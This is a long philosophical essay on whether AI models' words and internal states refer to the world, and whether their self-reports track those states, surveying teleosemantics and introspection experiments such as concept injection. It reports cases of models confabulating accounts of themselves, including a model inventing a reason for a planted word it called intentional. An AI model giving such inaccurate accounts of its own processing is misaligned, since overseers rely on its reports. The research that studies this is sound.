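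Whether a brain in a vat can refer to real trees depends on the details of the story. In the more familiar version, a scientist runs the vat, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the brain could presumably pick up the word "tree" from the scientist, who uses it for real trees. When the computer then simulates a tree and the brain thinks "There is a tree," its thought is false. A vision-language model resembles this brain more than Putnam's, because its word "mug" comes from human writing about real mugs. If someone feeds it a recording of a mug while the desk is empty and it outputs "There is a mug on the desk," the sentence is plausibly false, rather than true of a mug in the image.

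### A conversational test for reference

Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by seeing whether a person who exchanged typed messages with it could tell it from a human. Putnam adapts the test to find out whether a conversational partner's words refer to the same things ours do. He thinks that the test is excellent in practice but that a machine could pass it without referring to anything.

Putnam's example is a machine whose only link to the world is an electric typewriter. It can discuss the scenery of New England well, but it couldn't recognize an apple tree. Two such machines connected to each other would keep up their conversation even if the rest of the world disappeared. The machines lack what he calls language entry rules, which take a speaker from an experience of an apple to "I see an apple," and language exit rules, which take her from "I am going to buy some apples" to buying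 some. A vision-language model has something like the entry rules, and one that controls a robot arm has something like both. A text-only model can also output "I see an apple," so the sentence alone doesn't show which kind of system produced it.

Putnam considers the reply that the machine is indirectly connected to apples because its programmers have seen them. He thinks this connection is too weak, mainly because the machine would keep talking in the same way if apples ceased to exist. This requirement seems too demanding, since a prisoner who gets no news from outside would also keep talking in the same way, and she would still be referring to apples.

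Putnam's account of expert knowledge makes his verdict on the machine harder to defend. He admits he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are exactly the same. His word "elm" still refers to elms because he defers to people who can tell the difference. If membership in a community can make up for his inability to recognize an elm, it might also make up for a machine's inability to recognize an apple. The example also shows that a speaker's words can refer to something more specific than anything in her mind picks out.

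### How a state can be wrong

The causal constraint doesn't settle which of a state's causes the state is about, so it leaves Fodor's disjunction problem unsolved. Suppose horses usually trigger a certain state in a farmer, but a cow triggers it one dark night. We want to say that she has mistaken a cow for a horse, not that her state represents "horse or cow on a dark night."

Statistics don't solve the problem. Suppose the state occurs 100 times in a year, 95 times because of a horse and 5 times because of a cow in the dark. When the state occurs, the probability that a horse is there is 95 percent, but the probability that either a horse or a cow in the dark is there is 100 percent. So if the state refers to whatever it indicates most reliably, it refers to horses or cows in the dark, not just to horses.

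Choosing the most common cause gives the right answer for the farmer but fails in other cases. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that it can make sense for a predator detector to give many false alarms, because missing a predator could be fatal. If wind in the grass sets off 90 of every 100 alarms, wind is the most common cause, but the alarms still plausibly represent predators, and most of them are false.

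Teleosemantics, the view that a state's content depends on its function, offers a solution based on history. On the usual account of functions, the heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts helped animals survive by doing so. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but this doesn't explain why animals still have them. A heart that has stopped pumping still has its function but fails to perform it, so the account allows for malfunction.

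*The Vector Grounding Problem* applies this idea to neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Natural selection favored them because their activity carried information about edges and the rest of the brain used that information. They misrepresent when they become active without an edge, as they do when people see Kanizsa's triangle, a figure in which a triangle seems to have edges that aren't on the page. Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire because carrying that information isn't its function.

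The farmer's state became established through learning, because responding to horses helped her to feed, ride and avoid them. Cows on dark nights contributed nothing to that success, so the state doesn't represent them, even though they sometimes cause it. The account also explains the predator alarm, since animals with such alarms survived because of the few occasions when there really was a predator.

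History leaves some questions about content open. Whenever the farmer benefited from responding to a horse, she was also responding to a horse-shaped pattern of light, and philosophers dispute which link in this causal chain her state represents. She was also responding to undetached horse parts, so history does not obviously help with Quine's problem about rabbits.

### A duplicate with no history

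The best-known objection to teleosemantics uses Donald Davidson's story in which lightning strikes a swamp and rearranges its molecules into an exact physical duplicate of a living person. The duplicate walks to that person's house, greets his friends and asks for coffee. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so teleosemantics implies that his states have no functions and represent nothing. Many people find this very hard to believe of someone who reaches for a mug and drinks from it.

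Defenders usually accept this result, which follows from explaining error through history. They can say that the organ in the duplicate's chest pumps blood but has no function, since nothing selected it for pumping. They can also say that the duplicate starts learning immediately, so his states may soon acquire functions. Neither reply makes it more plausible that his first glance at the mug isn't about anything.

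A trained AI model could have a similar duplicate. Suppose a file of 100 billion random 16-bit numbers happened to match the trained model's weights exactly. This is possible, though the odds against it are about 2 to the power of 1.6 trillion to one. Both models would give the same output for every picture and prompt, including "I see a red mug." If history settles content, only the trained model has states that are about anything, and nobody could tell from the models' reports which one that is.

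Ordinary copies of a model don't raise this problem. When an engineer copies trained weights to another computer, the new file contains those weights because training selected them, so the copy plausibly shares the original's history.

### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything except through human interpretation. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each word leads only to more words. The same difficulty seems to arise for language models, which process vectors instead of symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this version the vector grounding problem.

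In a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an undersea cable through which two castaways exchange telegraph messages. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. They may not notice, but the octopus has never connected the signal for "coconut" with a coconut.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish referential grounding, which connects a representation to something in the world, from other relations that people call grounding. One of these, sensorimotor grounding, connects a word to sights, sounds and movements. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network's representations of words would be richly connected to images and sounds, but it would still have learned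 only from data that people produced. Connecting one representation to another doesn't explain how either is about the world.

In the final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they propose two conditions for referential grounding:

- **Causal-informational relation:** the internal state must carry information about something in the world, through a suitable causal connection.
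- **History of selection:** the state must have acquired the function of carrying that information.

They argue that even a model trained only on text can meet the causal condition, because people wrote the text and their words reflect their dealings with the world. Most people know about enriched uranium only through what others have said or written, and they can still think about it. A text-only model differs because it depends on other people's reports for everything.

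Their main argument that models meet the history condition relies on fine-tuning. After learning to predict text, a typical chatbot is trained further on people's rankings of its answers, which are based partly on accuracy. This training favors internal states that make the answers more accurate. Suppose it strengthens a state because that state helps the model give the right country for each city. The state's success then depends on where the cities are, so its function concerns the world as well as the text. The state can keep this function even if the model often makes mistakes, as the predator alarm can.

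One difficulty is that raters reward answers that seem accurate to them. If most of them share a false belief, training will reward the model for repeating it. So perhaps the model's states acquire the function of tracking what raters believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters often prefer an answer because they have checked it, and in those cases the facts help explain the reward. This reply is convincing for questions such as where a city is, but less so for questions raters can't check.

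They are more cautious about whether predicting text could be enough. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a network may predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorizing sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers found directions in the network's activations that corresponded to whether each square was empty, held by the player about to move, or held by the opponent. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square from the opponent's to the player's, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

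This experiment shows that the network used the information about the board to make its predictions. It is weaker evidence that the state refers to anything beyond the text. The position in an Othello game follows from the list of moves, so the state might be tracking a complicated feature of that list. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect the argument to work only in limited domains.

Another worry is that Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions are too easy to meet. Commenting on a summary by the two, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also adjust simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behavior. One could accept that a controller's state represents, say, temperature. That would be a modest claim, because the conditions concern only representation, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a system that meets them understands anything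 or is conscious.

### Models that process pictures or control robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving a model pictures is neither necessary nor sufficient to connect it with the world. They consider CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, a poor candidate for referential grounding because, in their view, its training didn't give its states a function that concerned anything beyond the images and text.

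It isn't clear that this fits with what they say about Othello-GPT. For many of CLIP's training images, someone photographed something and then described it. Tracking the kind of object in front of the camera would be an efficient way to match images with captions, just as tracking the board is an efficient way to predict moves. If efficiency can give Othello-GPT's states a function that concerns the board, it could presumably give CLIP's states a function that concerns mugs.

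Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that attaching a language model to a robot is enough. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps and a separate controller moves the robot. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the model's states acquire no new functions. More recent systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, language and movements together. Training keeps some of their states because those states help the robot act successfully, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think these systems are among the most interesting cases.

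A vision-language model that developers have fine-tuned to answer questions about pictures accurately seems a better candidate than CLIP. Suppose one of its states has acquired the function of carrying information about mugs. If an experimenter plants this state in the network when no mug is in view, the state still represents a mug and so misrepresents the scene. The account therefore explains how a planted state could be wrong, which a theory based only on the state's current cause can't easily do.

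Training history doesn't settle which mug the state is about, however. Training selected the state for its response to mugs in general, and the mug on this desk probably played no part in training. If the state refers to one particular mug, it must be because the camera connects the state to that mug.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly alien, since its training differs so much from human learning. For example, the state that leads a model to output "mug" might track small objects with handles that people tend to mention in captions. The model's word "mug" could still refer to mugs, because English speakers use it that way, even though the state behind it represented a slightly different category.

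### Structure as a rival basis

Some theories of representation hold that a system's states represent things partly through structural correspondence, in which the relations among the states match the relations among the things. A city map, for example, represents the city partly because points on it stand in the same spatial relations as places in the city.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe several experiments that found such correspondences in language models. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave models a few color words with the numerical codes that screens use for those colors, then asked for the codes of other color words. GPT-3, which had learned only from text, did well. Patel and Pavlick also described small grids in text and found that GPT-3 could learn direction words from a few examples and apply them in new grids. Other researchers used models' internal representations to estimate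 the coordinates of cities more accurately than chance.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) develops a related view. People's use of words to refer to things has left patterns in the relations among words, and training can turn these patterns into stable numerical relations inside a model. According to the paper, if a model's states come to refer to anything, this process will be the reason.

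One structure can fit many different things. Going clockwise around the compass, east comes after north, south after east, west after south, and north after west. Suppose four states stand for these directions and are related in the same way. If the state for north is matched with east instead, the state for east with south, and so on, every relation still holds. The four states therefore fit the compass in four ways, and nothing in the structure makes one of them correct.

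In Patel and Pavlick's experiment, GPT-3 could also work with rotated grids once it had seen examples of how the direction words applied. The structure may have helped it learn quickly from those examples, but it needed the examples to settle which way was north. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise argue that indefinitely many networks of representations could be coherent, and that some further connection to the world must pick out the right one.

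A richer structure would fit fewer things. Human color space, for instance, has asymmetries that make it hard to swap blue and yellow without anyone noticing. But even a structure with no symmetries could match more than one thing in the world, so structure alone seems unlikely to settle reference.

### Names passed from speaker to speaker

A separate argument concerns the words that models produce. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* begins with Martha, a woman who has lived in isolation and has never heard of Barack Obama. A conspiracy theorist tells her, "Barack Obama was not born in the United States." The only thing she has heard about Obama is false, but she can now ask who he is and whether he is still alive. So she can use the name to refer to Obama without knowing a description that fits him.

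Koch prefers Kripke's explanation. Someone first gives a person a name, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. Martha joins the chain by hearing the name and intending to use it as the previous speaker did. If you heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to your pet aardvark, you would lack that intention, and your use of the name would refer to the aardvark.

A language model's training text contains names that people used as part of such chains. Koch assumes that models have no mental states and therefore can't intend to continue anyone's use of a name. But he thinks Kripke required this intention only to ensure continuity with earlier uses. Even a person needs it only when she first learns a name, and afterwards she keeps referring to the same thing unless she decides to use the name differently. Developers design language models to use words as people used them in the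 training text, and Koch argues that this design provides the same continuity. He extends the argument to kind terms.

Others also look for reference that doesn't require the model to have intentions. Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, approaches the question using Kripke's and Keith Donnellan's criticisms of the view that names refer through descriptions. *Does ChatGPT refer?* (2025) denies that models join human chains of communication, but argues that their outputs can be meaningful and true because designers intended the models to produce true answers to questions.

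Mitchell Green objects that a person can look at a beach ball and describe it as red, while a language model without perception can't. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that this doesn't matter for names, since Kripke's account allows people to refer to things they couldn't recognize. Green offers another explanation of how models' words refer. If he utters the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" with some sensitivity to its grammar, "mbwa" refers to dogs even if he doesn't know what the word means. He thinks models' words keep their ordinary meanings because models are sensitive to grammar too.

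Koch answers that producing a word of a language requires the intention to speak that language. Someone whose cough happens to sound like "go" hasn't said the word. This answer causes trouble for his own view. If a model's design can replace the intention to keep a name's reference, it could presumably also replace the intention to speak English. If it can't, then by Koch's standard the model hasn't produced an English name.

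Koch's argument concerns what words refer to, and he leaves open whether a model itself refers to anything by producing them. If he is right, and his argument extends to a word like "mug," the word refers to mugs even when the model's camera is unplugged, and the output "I see a red mug" is then meaningful and false. But the word would refer to mugs whatever internal state produced it, so its reference isn't evidence of what that state is about.

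### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye reject all these accounts of how models' words refer. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that a sentence has a literal meaning only if whoever produced it had certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita sees a piece of sporting equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so her listeners naturally take her to be talking about the equipment, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that what she said is false. If so, her intention settles what "bat" refers to in her sentence, and nothing settles it when a model without intentions outputs the same sentence.

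Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the argument to all words, because sounds and marks have no meaning by themselves and conventions differ between communities. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean part of a car in Britain, and they think the speaker's intention determines which convention applies.

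Externalists can reply that deference makes up for the missing intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that this sometimes happens with people. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat and reports it without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, the original speaker's intention settles what her report means. A model that repeats a sentence from an article might be in a similar position. But when it produces a new sentence, there is no single earlier speaker to defer to. Koch's account explains how a model could continue an existing practice, but the model's training text contains two separate practices of using the word "bat."

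An internal state might settle which practice the model is continuing. Language models produce different vectors for the same word in different contexts. If the state that led to "bat" had the function of tracking flying mammals, that could be a reason to interpret the word as referring to them. The reference of an ambiguous word would then depend partly on the content of the model's states, and not entirely on human speakers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could object that such a state isn't an intention to communicate. But Sita's case shows at most that something about the speaker has to select a meaning, and it isn't clear that only an intention could do this.

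They argue that models lack the right intentions partly because models learn only from text and so have no information about the things words refer to. This argument doesn't apply in the same way to a vision-language model, but they also argue that the way models are trained and process information rules out such intentions. They allow that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from outputs that have no meaning. A user might learn from "I see a red mug" that there is a mug on the desk, much as she might learn the temperature from the height of the mercury in a thermometer.

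Their argument is especially relevant to reports about particular things. Suppose a model outputs "That mug is red." It could have inherited the reference of "mug" and "red" from human speakers, but no chain of speakers connects "that" to the mug on the desk. When a person says the sentence, her attention and intentions help settle which mug she means. For the model, the obvious substitute is an internal state connected to the mug through a camera. If the camera were unplugged, the model could still output the sentence, and "mug" and "red" could still have their usual reference, but "that" would refer to nothing.

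## Whether an AI's report depends on the state it describes

Even if causes and training history settle what a model's internal states refer to, its reports might still be good evidence of that reference, but only if they depend on the states they seem to describe. The first step of the argument from reports to reference relies on this dependence. In its neutral version, which doesn't assume that the model has experiences, the step is that matching reports come from matching internal states. We have a special reason to doubt this for language models, because they learned phrases such as "it looks red to me" from people.

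### Echoes of human reports

If a test for an inner state looks for the words people use when they are in that state, a language model can pass without being in it, even if no one is trying to deceive anyone. Jonathan Birch and others call this the gaming problem. Zakharova explains in *Missing the Subject* that developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing and then train them further to act like a helpful human assistant. Both kinds of training favor output that resembles what a person would write.

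A model that imitates human writing might also compute something like a person's state of mind, in order to predict what that person would write about a sunset. The model's report would then depend on an internal state, but that state would represent a typical person's reaction. Murray Shanahan suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a role, so that the character can have beliefs and feelings that the model lacks. Zakharova compares this to a fictional character's diary, which can be full of introspection even though the character doesn't exist.

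In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included picturing the animals on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times. Human writers often read their work aloud, but the model had no way to do so, and Comșa and Shanahan think the description was mimicry.

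A visual report might be partly mimicry. When a model outputs "It looks red to me," the word "red" may depend on the picture, while "looks" and "to me" come from the way people talk. Evidence that one part of a report depends on an internal state doesn't show that the rest does.

### A causal condition

Comșa and Shanahan propose that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They call this definition lightweight because it doesn't require the direct access that people supposedly have to their own minds. A model's description of how it wrote a poem doesn't meet the definition, because its content most likely came from what people have written about writing.

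Their other example is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If one token scores 2 and another scores 1, the first is about seven times as likely as the second at a temperature of 0.5, but only about twice as likely at 1.5. People have no such setting, so a model can't report its temperature correctly just by copying human self-reports.

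Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote plainly that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW." At 1.5, it wrote a strange sentence about stampeding hordes and answered "HIGH." The temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the style affected the answer, so these reports meet the definition. Comșa and Shanahan offered them as illustrations and didn't measure how often such answers are right.

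In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that the definition is too easy to meet. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. If he reads it and correctly reports a fever, a causal process links his temperature to his report, but he hasn't introspected.

They also tested four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported their temperature as "HIGH" after being asked for a crazy sentence and "LOW" after being asked for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. In a second test, the models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's, and their accuracy was no better than chance.

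Song and colleagues therefore require privileged self-access. They define introspection as more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the human example of hunger, which you can know you feel without observing your own behavior. If a model works out its state by reading its own output, anyone else who reads the output can do the same, so the self-report adds no evidence about reference.

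The evidence for privileged access is mixed. In *Looking Inward* (2024), fine-tuned models predicted their own behavior in hypothetical situations better than other models trained on records of that behavior, though they struggled when the behavior involved a long output, such as a story. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they would respond, but that success doesn't transfer easily between tasks. But the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison in which a model's judgments of grammar matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than other models' judgments did.

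In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found a flaw in another type of test. Earlier researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activations, and the model learned from examples to predict a new sentence's group. The sentences described actions, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her," and in one version the groups closely followed whether the action was wrong. The model could therefore succeed by judging whether the action was wrong. When Singh and colleagues used activation patterns unrelated to the sentences' meaning, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the larger group.

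### Four criteria for introspection

To rule out such shortcuts, an experimenter can change a model's internal state directly and see whether its report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models at Anthropic, the company that develops them. He requires a report to meet four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the description of the internal state is correct.
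- **Grounding:** the description depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that outputs "I am a transformer-based language model" may be right only because training taught it that sentence.
- **Internality:** the state's influence doesn't pass through the model's earlier output. Gemini's temperature reports fail here.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers the fact that it is in the state, and the report comes from this.

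Grounding requires a report to vary with the internal state it describes, much as Lewis's condition for seeing requires an experience to vary with the scene. Metacognitive representation is harder to establish. Suppose someone stimulates a network so that it tends to output "love," and then asks what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" because that is a normal way to answer, and then add "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence would be accurate and grounded even if nothing in the network represented that it was thinking about love.

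Lindsey tries to avoid this problem by asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought, because an inclination to output "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes." He acknowledges that this test gives only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

### Concept injection

For the concept of a mug, Lindsey's procedure would go as follows:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about mugs" and record the activations in one layer just before the answer begins.
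2. Do the same for many other words, and subtract their average from the mug activations. The result is a vector for the concept.
3. Start a new conversation. Tell the model that an experimenter may inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
4. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, add the vector to the activations in that layer.
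5. Ask the same question in other runs without adding anything.

Step 4 replaces the original activation h with h′ = h + sv, where v is the concept vector and s is the injection strength. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the mug prompt gives (3, 5) and the average for other words is (3, 1), the mug vector is the difference, (0, 4). Injecting it at strength 2 changes an activation of (2, 2) into (2, 10).

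Lindsey used 50 randomly chosen words. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identified the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of injection runs at the best strength and in the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 runs without an injection, neither it nor any of the other publicly released versions reported an injected thought.

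Injections might have made the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answered with "no," and "yes" answers didn't become more common. He also considered whether the model was claiming to detect a thought in order to bring up the concept. When he told it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18 percent of 50 runs.

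The result depends heavily on training and on how the question is asked. Base models, which had been trained only to predict text, detected injected concepts no more often than they raised false alarms. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the setup, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognized the injected concept.

A positive answer from Opus 4.1 is therefore good evidence of an injection in this setup, but a denial is only weak evidence that there was none. Suppose there are 100 runs with an injection and 100 without. If the model detects 20 injections and denies an injection in every other run, 80 of its 180 denials, or 44 percent, come from runs with an injection. The same denial can follow very different internal states, which contradicts the neutral version of the argument's first step.

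In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean," the answer was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection clearly affected the output, but the self-report was wrong. Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected thought about dust at a suitable strength, but at high strengths an injection of "dust" led to the output "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust." The same vector can thus lead to a true report about the model's state or a false one about its surroundings, depending on the injection strength.

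### Thoughts, text and intentions

In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept such as "bread" while a model processed an unrelated sentence. He then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. At suitable strengths, Opus 4.1 could often name a word close to the injected one and also copy the sentence exactly. All the models performed well above chance, so the injection didn't just make them treat "bread" as part of the text. If the same held for pictures, a vision-language model could describe an empty desk correctly while reporting an injected thought about a mug.

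Lindsey also tested reports about intentions. He put the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude models usually answered that it was an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread into the model's processing before the word appeared, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it was intentional, and it sometimes invented a reason. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting bread only after the word had appeared, didn't have this effect.

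The answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state, but it did not indicate that the state had come from an experimenter. Externalists would consider this a serious limitation, because they think where a state comes from helps determine what it refers to.

### What a detection report responds to

Singh and colleagues point out that, in Lindsey's main experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same runs, so his results can't show which of these the reports respond to. A report that seems to be about altered activations might come from a mechanism that responds to any unusual state. The disjunction problem therefore also arises for states that are supposed to represent other states.

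To separate the possibilities, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they used only the prompt to push a model toward a concept, without changing its activations. Four open-weight models often classified these runs as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so the finding may not apply to them.

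Detecting a change also seems to be separate from identifying the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with large open models and found that the models could detect an injection without reliably naming its content. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple." If injections of two different concepts both lead a model to report a thought about an apple, the same report again comes from different states.

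A state can also fail to show up in a report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its internal activity contained clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

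The prompt also helped with identifying the concept, raising the information that the recovered concepts carried about the injected ones from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the higher figure is about a third of the maximum. Training can help more. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Rivera and Africa in which fine-tuned models detected up to 95.5 percent of injections and identified 71.2 percent of concepts that hadn't appeared in their training.

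### From an injection to a report

A more recent experiment doesn't require judging free-form answers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a prompt containing ten labeled words. They either injected a concept at one of the word positions or left the activations alone, and the text was the same either way. The models had to give the label of the affected position or answer "none." Zou and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, so the models couldn't infer anything from their own earlier output.

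The results below are averages over six ways of labeling the positions. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Zou and colleagues had kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so these figures are higher than they would be for concepts in general. Some results were also much worse than the averages. When the labels were digits in a random order, LLaMA correctly answered "none" in only 13 percent of runs without an injection. But accuracy fell below chance when random vectors of the same size were injected, and putting the concept words into the text instead of injecting them didn't produce accurate answers either. So the models weren't simply responding to the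 size of the disturbance or to a particular word.

Zou and colleagues then traced how the injection affected the answer by looking at attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call "gate heads", affected whether a model reported any position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer had the most influence on which position it reported.

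To test this, they gave the gate heads the outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads the outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 percent of runs and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 percent. When the gate heads had their normal outputs, the models reported fewer positions, even if the router heads carried information about an injection.

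This is strong evidence that some reports depend on internal states through an identifiable mechanism. Singh and colleagues could accept this and still doubt that the mechanism represents the states as states. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation got too large. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is a form of introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria. For the question of reference, it matters more that the models' answers named a position, because an answer such as "six" can be correct whatever the injected vector represents, even if it represents nothing.

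### Reports that share a cause with behavior

Injected states are artificial, so we also need evidence about states that arise without an experimenter's interference. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied preferences that models had learned in training. They trained models to make choices on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had weights for five features, including price and noise, and preferred the option with the higher weighted total. The training data contained only the choices, not the weights.

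In separate conversations, Atkinson and colleagues asked the model to report the weights. They measured faithfulness, their term for the correlation between the reported weights and those that best explained the model's choices. Early in training, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters already chose well. The weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the characters' real weights, but faithfulness was only 0.25. Later in training, the correlation with the real weights was 0.92 and faithfulness was 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report the weights.

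An accurate report might still come from a separate mechanism that happens to agree with the one that produces the choices. Researchers call this causal bypassing. To look for a shared cause, Atkinson and colleagues compared 32 models that reported faithfully with 32 that didn't. They estimated how much each weight they had added in training contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns.

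They also switched on only the groups of added weights that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer groups to recover the same share of the effect, which suggests that their choices and reports shared more of their causes.

The similarity scores of the two kinds of model overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's reports are unreliable. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some models with accurate reports and low scores may be "correct confabulators," which are right for the wrong reasons. The experiment also concerned stable preferences, which a model could report accurately even if it couldn't report its current response to a picture.

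*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that the components a model uses to detect anomalies also help it report signals that arise in its own processing. This supports the idea that injection experiments reveal something about ordinary self-reports, but it leaves open whether models have privileged access.

### Proprioception

Proprioception lets people know where their limbs are without looking. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, argues that a similar ability in AI is easier to study than introspection, because researchers can check the answers. Many current models contain groups of small networks called experts, and a router chooses which experts process each token. A question such as "Which expert ranked highest for the word 'cat' in layer 17?" has a definite answer that doesn't appear in the text.

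Geiping trained models to answer such questions. Because training could change which experts a model used, he took the correct answers from the model's current state. His main model had 32 experts in each of these layers, so a random guess would be right about 3 percent of the time. A table of the most common expert for each word and layer was right 19 percent of the time. A model trained only on this question was right 70.5 percent of the time in conversation, and 62.5 percent of the time in the cases that the table got wrong.

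Other questions were harder. Models were right only 8.4 percent of the time when asked what share of the total routing weight the leading expert received, compared with 5.6 percent for a table. They were right 78.1 percent of the time on a question about probabilities at an intermediate layer, but a table reached 76.5 percent, so the high score is weak evidence that their answers depended on the current state.

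Geiping requires a report to change when the internal state changes naturally, even if the text stays the same. He could test this because tiny rounding differences can change which expert the router chooses when two are almost tied. The model usually named one of the two experts but was effectively guessing which one the router had chosen, so its reports depended on which experts were almost tied but not on the router's choice between them. When he changed the routing artificially, the model did better than chance, except when he replaced the top expert with a random one.

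### Why a reliable report leaves reference open

Suppose a future model passes all these tests perfectly. An experimenter plants a mug-related state in it while its camera shows an empty desk, and the model outputs "I notice a thought about a mug." The report is true of the model's internal state and depends on that state in the right way, although no mug caused the state. An observer can learn from the report that the model is in the state researchers label "mug," but not why that label is correct.

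Lindsey's method relies on such labels. He counts an answer as correct if it matches the word he used to make the vector, so his choice of the word "mug" fixes in advance what the state is supposed to be about. He notes that it is difficult to determine exactly what a vector means to a model and that his vectors may have meanings besides the intended one. A vector made from the prompt "Tell me about mugs" could represent mugs, the word "mug" or the topic of a conversation about mugs, and the model might report a thought about a mug in each case.

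He also injected random vectors, which have no such label. At high strengths, the model reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 runs, but the words it gave followed no clear pattern. Nobody could tell whether the words were right, because nobody knew what the vectors represented. Self-reports can't easily supply that information, since researchers need an independent account of what a state represents before they can check a report about it.

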